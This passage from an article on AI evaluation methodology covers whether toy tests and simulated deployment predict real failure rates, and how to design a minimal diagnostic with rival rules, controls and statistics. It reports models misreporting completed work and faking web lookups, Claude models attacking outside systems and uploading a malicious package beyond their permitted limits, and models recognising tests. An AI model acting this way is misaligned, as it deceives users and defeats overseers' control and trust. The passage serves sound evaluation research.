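The predictions were much worse for six kinds of failure most connected with agentic work, such as misreporting completed work or promising to carry out tasks in the background. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. The exact figure matters little, because a ratio can become very large when a predicted rate is close to zero. However, the predictions for these failures were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise.

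The likely reason is that WildChat contains few situations in which these failures could occur. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had one or two user messages, and few resembled long tasks with tools. A model is unlikely to lie about a tool's output in a conversation that gives it no reason to use the tool. However, WildChat did reveal one such failure at about the right rate, GPT-5.1's habit of using web search as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up.

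Predictions based on recent private conversations were still inaccurate when tools were involved. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of this calculator trick was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. To find out why predictions failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. The errors were still large, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been about 2.5.

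Differences between simulated and real use can be reduced. In a separate study of coding agents, researchers gave a simulator copies of the original code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to network services. When another model had to choose which of two continuations was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids. The expected rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

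### What validation of a toy test would require

WildChat's prompts are old, but real people wrote them for their own purposes, so their moderate success does not show that toy prompts can predict failure rates. Researchers could use the same method to test whether toy prompts can. They would need to name the real failure that the toy test is meant to predict, give the test to several models before release, and record a prediction for each. After release, they would measure the failure in real use with a fixed grader. The even-number task described earlier has no such record, and it is not obvious which failure in ordinary use should correspond to printing an odd number.

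OpenAI did something similar with a more conventional kind of test, a set of real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For each kind of disallowed content, the researchers used earlier models to fit the relationship

log(rate in real use) = a + b · log(rate on the test),

and then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. A toy test could use the same formula, since its failure rate does not have to equal the real one. But a and b would rest on very few data points, because a developer has only a few comparable released models.

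The selected prompts were poor predictors of changes in real failure rates. When the rate of a failure changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for simulated deployment. Selecting prompts for difficulty may have removed much of the information about ordinary use.

A useful test should also predict a new model's failure rates more accurately than assuming they will match the previous model's. Simulated deployment did not clearly do this for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, but not on average. It did better where the rates had changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases.

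Models' ability to recognise tests is a further obstacle. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify records of its own behaviour, it identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. Toy tests are probably just as easy to recognise. They might still predict real failures, but if newer models respond differently to being tested, the relationship fitted on older models would no longer hold.

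One comparison is more encouraging for artificial tests. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found something misaligned in their replies to WildChat prompts, then compared this with a published ranking from Petri, which uses simulated scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. But both rankings may mainly reflect general quality, such as how often a model invents facts. The comparison also did not include failure rates in real use for the other companies' models.

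### Real incidents taken back to the laboratory

Researchers can also start with a real failure and design a controlled test based on it. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

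Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None had included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within the permitted limits. The models had shown milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier tests, so Anthropic knew about the general tendency but not what it could lead to.

To study what caused the incidents, Anthropic edited some of the evidence in the incident records and restarted the models partway through. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when it saw stronger signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue an attack when the record contained clues that nobody had authorised it. This method provides the control of a matched pair in a context that actually led to harm.

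Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

### The cases compared

| Finding | First setting | Later setting | What carried over | What did not |
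|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | Fine-tuning on insecure code | Reinforcement learning on production coding tasks | Direction | A consistent size, when others repeated the later experiment with open models |
| Chat-based safety training restores good behaviour | Chat evaluations | Agentic tasks | | The good behaviour |
| Instructions against bias make hiring decisions fair | CVs that differ only in names | The same kind of CVs with company details | | The fairness, with gaps of up to 12 points |
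| An internal correction removes hiring bias | Short synthetic scenarios | Real CVs with company details | Direction, approximate size and probably mechanism | |
| Public chats predict failure rates | WildChat | Real use of ChatGPT | Approximate size for ordinary chat failures | Accuracy for agentic failures |
| Selected difficult prompts predict changes in failure rates | Prompts that had caused earlier failures | Real use of ChatGPT | Little, with the direction right 54% of the time | Most of the predictive value |
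| Newer Claude models attack outside systems less often | Simulated security exercise | Real internet | Unknown | Unknown |

The two clearest cases of false reassurance, in chat-based safety training and in hiring, both began with a good result in a simple setting. This fits the earlier calculation that a pass is weak evidence if flawed models often pass too. But these cases cannot show how often findings from simple tests carry over to real use, because researchers tend to follow up results that are striking or in doubt, and a simple test that agreed with real use would be less likely to lead to a paper.

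## How to design a minimal diagnostic

A sound simple test can still give false reassurance, as in the hiring study, and no tester can anticipate every condition that matters. But a good design can rule out the most likely alternative explanations of a result and show where the result stops holding as the task becomes more realistic. The office assistant is again the example.

### Write down the rival rules

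The tester first defines the intended concept precisely enough that two people would classify every item the same way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. An artificial task avoids this dispute because the tester can set the facts. In the office, an item is secret if the briefing says only certain people may know it, and public if the briefing says anyone can read it.

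The tester then lists the other rules the model might have learned and writes down what each predicts.

| Rule | Secret, stamped | Secret, unstamped | Public, stamped | Public, unstamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold if secret | Withhold | Withhold | Answer | Answer |
| Withhold if stamped | Withhold | Answer | Withhold | Answer |
| Withhold if secret or stamped | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Answer |
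| Withhold if secret and stamped | Withhold | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Withhold everything | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

No two rows are the same, so if a model followed one of these rules perfectly, its answers would identify the rule. The unstamped public items are needed, even though they look easy, because only they separate "withhold everything" from "withhold if secret or stamped". Lin describes a test of social understanding that lacked such a control. LLaMA2-70B beat humans at recognising that a speaker had given offence unknowingly. When researchers added stories in which the speaker did know, the model still said the speaker didn't, so its high score had come from a habit of giving that answer. For the same reason, IH-Challenge includes requests that look forbidden but are allowed.

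If two rules predict the same answer to every prompt, the tester needs more kinds of prompt. Suppose every secret in the test is a merger plan and every public item is a canteen menu. The rule "withhold anything about mergers" then predicts the same answers as the rule "withhold anything secret". To separate them, the tester can write each briefing in four versions that differ only in the stamp and in the sentence about who may know the item. The test then includes merger plans that are public because newspapers have already reported them, and menus that are secret because they are for a surprise party.

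### Check the task, then change one feature

Before introducing any conflict, the tester checks that the model can do everything else the task requires. Lin recounts that researchers took failures on two kinds of puzzle as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning. A later critique found that some correct solutions exceeded the output limit and that some puzzles had no solution. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing the supporting skills separately. In the office task, these skills include finding the sentence about who may know an item and answering in the required format.

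The tester then adds the "confidential" stamp and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A second version uses an equally odd but irrelevant stamp, such as "laminated", as a control, like the random technical terms in the study of prompt-injection defences. If "laminated" raises withholding as much as "confidential" does, the model is reacting to the presence of a stamp rather than its meaning. When the suspected trigger is an instruction's place in the prompt, the tester swaps the contents of the system and user messages instead.

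Changing one word can still change several parts of the model's interpretation. In a pricing experiment that Lin describes, researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model apparently inferred that competitors' prices had risen too, and over part of the price range it became *more* likely to buy as the price rose. Stating the competitors' prices would prevent that inference but also draw unusual attention to them. The sentence about the lobby should therefore appear in both the stamped and unstamped versions of the office example, so that any extra attention it attracts affects both.

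### Vary the wording and settle the meaning

The tester should word each briefing in several ways, vary the order of the items and the answer format, and use every variation equally often in all four cells. Otherwise, a model's preference for the first item, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of the stamp.

The right answer should stay clear throughout, and readers who do not know the hypothesis can confirm that it does. Lin points out that a vague prompt may lead the model to do something the tester never intended, while a prompt that spells out the desired behaviour measures whether the model obeys that instruction. A tester can run both kinds. If the assistant handles stamped menus correctly only when told that stamps do not matter, it can follow the secrecy rule but does not apply it unprompted.

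It is harder to find out whether the model treats the task as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not show whether it recognised a test while answering. A model may also behave more safely because of what it has learned about evaluations without mentioning them. The tester can instead make some prompts look more like tests than others and compare the stamp's effect across them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a similar comparison, in which answers to the most test-like questions changed as much after harmful fine-tuning as answers to the rest. This is only partly reassuring, since all the questions were recognisably artificial.

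That study also gives a reason to run every test with written reasoning both on and off. The researcher fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

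### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives the assistant 200 prompts in each cell and obtains these results. All the numbers are invented.

| | "Confidential" present | "Confidential" absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | 98% withheld | 35% withheld |
| **Public** | 80% withheld | 3% withheld |

To find the average effect of the word, the tester compares the columns within each row and takes the mean:

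½ × [(98 − 35) + (80 − 3)] = ½ × (63 + 77) = 70 percentage points.

For the effect of actual secrecy, the comparison is between the rows within each column:

½ × [(98 − 80) + (35 − 3)] = ½ × (18 + 32) = 25 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p, measured on n independent prompts, as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the four cells, this comes to about 1.0, 3.4, 2.8 and 1.2 points. Each average effect adds and subtracts all four rates and halves the result, so both have the same standard error:

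½ × √(1.0² + 3.4² + 2.8² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.3 points.

The 95% intervals (±1.96 standard errors) run from about 65 to 75 for the word and from about 20 to 30 for secrecy. A model that followed the secrecy rule perfectly would show an effect of 0 for the word and 100 for secrecy, and one that followed the word rule would show the reverse. This assistant takes secrecy into account, but the word has almost three times as large an effect. It discloses 65% of unstamped secrets, which is probably the more serious fault.

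Average effects can't distinguish the rule "withhold if secret or stamped", which is overcautious, from "withhold if secret and stamped", which leaks. Both rules produce an average effect of 50 for secrecy and 50 for the stamp, so only the four separate rates distinguish them.

The stamp also seems to increase withholding more for public items (77 percentage points) than for secrets (63). The 14-point difference is three times its standard error of 4.7, but it may arise only because stamped secrets are withheld almost 100% of the time, so their rate could hardly rise further. Odds, the number of items withheld for each one disclosed, have no upper limit. The stamp multiplies the odds by about 91 for secrets and 129 for public items, a difference that chance could easily produce with these sample sizes.

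An ordinary test would probably miss the problem. Suppose that stamped secrets and unstamped public items each make up 49.5% of real requests, and each crossed cell 0.5%. The assistant's overall error rate is then

0.495 × 2% + 0.495 × 3% + 0.005 × 65% + 0.005 × 80% ≈ 3.2%,

so a random sample of requests would show it to be right about 97% of the time.

### Two other ways to get the same table

A model that often cannot work out who may know an item could also produce these results. Suppose it follows the secrecy rule when it can work this out, and otherwise relies on the stamp as the best evidence available. If it works this out for 35% of unstamped secrets and 20% of stamped public items, it will withhold 35% of those secrets and 80% of those public items. Asking the model only who may know each item would expose the problem, because it would often answer wrongly.

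A correct answer shows that the model can find the fact, but not that it did so when deciding whether to disclose. Lin cites a case in which GPT-4 identified what a character knew when asked which possibility was more likely, but would not commit to an answer when asked directly. So the tester can also move the sentence about who may know the item right next to the item. If withholding of stamped public items then falls from 80% to nearly 3%, the model had overlooked the sentence.

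An ambiguous prompt could also produce the results in the table. The assistant may read a stamp as the employer's order to keep a document secret and a missing stamp as permission to share it, and so withhold most stamped menus and disclose most unstamped plans. The prompt could remove this ambiguity by saying that the stamps are left over from an old filing system and mean nothing. Better behaviour would not prove that the original prompt was ambiguous, though, because a clear instruction might also override a real habit, as in the shutdown experiments.

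A new label makes a better test. The briefing can explain that this company writes "amber" where others use a secrecy stamp. If the assistant responds to what the stamp means, it should withhold public items marked "amber" about as often as it withheld those marked "confidential", but if it depends on the word "confidential", it should mostly answer. Renaming the reward field in the even-number task served a similar purpose.

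| Extra condition | Relies on the word | Cannot tell who may know the item | Takes the stamp as an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only question is who may know the item | Correct | Often wrong | Correct |
| "Amber" replaces "confidential" on public items | Mostly answers | Mostly withholds | Mostly withholds |
| The briefing says that stamps mean nothing | Withholds, unless the instruction overrides the habit | Hard to predict | Answers |

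### Whether the score measures what its name claims

These checks concern construct validity, whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% offered any evidence of it. Lin cites a strict definition, under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A test of "reliance on the word" should therefore give a higher score when a model relies on the word more.

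Researchers can check this directly by training several models on office data in which the stamp predicts secrecy in half, three quarters or all of the examples. The effect of the stamped word should rise with that proportion. The study of disposition drift calls such steps "known doses" and adds a null test, in which two sets of answers from an unchanged model should show no difference. The diagnostic should also agree with other measures of the same habit, such as one that puts the word in a file name, and much less with measures of other traits, such as general caution.

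Scoring can also go wrong. If the assistant confirms that a merger is planned but does not name the other company, a grader could count the reply as a pass or a fail. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined safety ratings by three AI graders. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. In the drift study, by contrast, most of the noise came from the tested model and little from the grader.

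Messing measured how safe the answers are, which depends on how strict the grader is. The drift study compared a model before and after training, so a grader that was equally strict both times would not affect the difference. A minimal diagnostic also compares conditions, so it has the same protection as long as the grader's errors do not depend on the stamp. To make sure they don't, the tester can delete the stamp from the transcripts before grading and have people score a sample.

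### Two hundred prompts may not be two hundred observations

The standard error of 2.3 points assumes that the 200 prompts in a cell are independent, but testers often reach that number by writing, say, 20 briefings and rewording each ten times. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such repetition using school maths problems. A small model's score varied between random draws of 100 problems with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

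With m prompts per template, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how similar the results from one template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths problems. If the office briefings were as similar, ten wordings each would multiply the standard error by 2.8, to about 6.5 points. The intervals would then run from 57 to 83 for the word and from 12 to 38 for secrecy, and the 200 prompts in a cell would carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04, which would raise the standard error only to 2.7. A tester therefore needs a small pilot to find out which case applies.

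When every briefing appears in all four cells, the calculation is simpler. The tester works out the effect of the word for each briefing and averages the results. The standard error is the standard deviation of these effects divided by the square root of the number of briefings. Differences in difficulty between briefings largely cancel. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. The tester also averages repeated answers to a prompt within its briefing, because they reduce the effect of randomness in the model's replies but do not add a new situation.

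Miller's formula for planning a test shows how many briefings this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

n ≈ 7.85 × s² / δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the effect between briefings. If s is 50 points, detecting an effect of 10 points takes about 200 briefings, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 785. A 70-point effect would show up in far fewer, but the checks for oddity and ambiguity often depend on smaller differences.

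With few prompts, the usual confidence intervals, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), are too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, these intervals have zero width. For example, if the assistant withholds none of 20 items, the estimated standard error is zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 16% in this case.

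### From the simplest version to realistic use

Guidance for evaluators tends to favour realism. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to imitate the conditions of use as far as practical and to avoid contrived scenarios. That is good advice for predicting how a model will perform. It is less helpful for finding a cause, because a realistic file contains other hints of secrecy. (The network's guidance does not cover tests of how a model tends to behave, which is what a minimal diagnostic is.)

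A tester can get both benefits by keeping the four cells and changing what surrounds them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effect of the word is 70 points in a one-paragraph briefing, 66 in a ten-page one and 61 in an email thread, but only 12 when the assistant looks up the files with software tools. The tester would next add the tools to the one-paragraph briefing. If the effect fell to about 12 there too, the tools would explain the drop. Otherwise, the explanation would have to involve the combination of tools and longer material.

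The tester should run all these versions even if the model passes the simplest one, as the models in the hiring study did. The tester should also run the same prompts on other models, including later releases of the same model. Even a consistent effect across all these versions and models would not show how often a model fails in actual use, because that also depends on how common each kind of request is.

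### Commit to a prediction and protect the test

Running another version of a prompt costs almost nothing, so a tester can keep revising until the expected result appears. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their prompts, models and analysis in advance and disclose how many versions they have already tried. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that almost no AI safety evaluations are registered this way.

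The registered plan should name a result that would count against the hypothesis. In the office example, the tester could commit to rejecting the claim of substantial reliance on the word if the whole 95% interval lies below 10 points. A non-significant result alone would not be enough, since a small test can easily miss a large effect.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a stricter safeguard, registering the experiment and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. In tests with settings deliberately chosen to produce false findings on existing models, the false finding disappeared on the next model in about 73% of cases. For a minimal diagnostic, though, a result that disappears is hard to interpret, because the old model may really have had a shortcut that the new one lacks. New briefings are a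 better check on a claim about one model, while testing the next release is more useful for a claim about models in general.

The test also has to stay out of training data. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and filter out documents containing the test. Neither measure protects against training on similar material. Such training made Anthropic's blackmail test less informative. The tester can generate new briefings for each round and keep one or two kinds of trigger unpublished. If a model improves on the word "confidential" but not on an unpublished trigger, it has probably learned to handle the test.

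### What a report should state

A report should let readers repeat the test and judge how broadly its conclusion applies. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered that in advance. A full report on the office test would cover the following points.

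| What to state | In the office example |
|---|---|
| Concept and rival rules | Secrecy as the briefing defines it, and the five rules with their predictions |
| Model and settings | Exact version, date, system prompt, sampling settings, and whether reasoning was on |
| Prompts | Full text, number of separate briefings, wordings per briefing, and drafts tried earlier |
| Scoring | What counts as withholding, how graders treated partial or unusable answers, and how often they agreed with people |
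| Results | All four rates, both average effects, and intervals that allow for related prompts |
| Controls | Results for the comprehension question, "laminated", "amber" and the more test-like prompts |
| Prediction | The result that would have counted against the hypothesis, and where the tester registered it |
| Reach | The models and levels of realism tested, and any version in which the effect disappeared |

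The tester should also report whether the intervals apply only to these prompts or to all prompts of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, shows that two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider set it represents. If all the controls indicated that the word itself caused the effect, the office tester could write that stamping short invented briefings "confidential" raised withholding by about 70 points in this model, and that the stamp's meaning, its oddity and misreading did not explain the increase.
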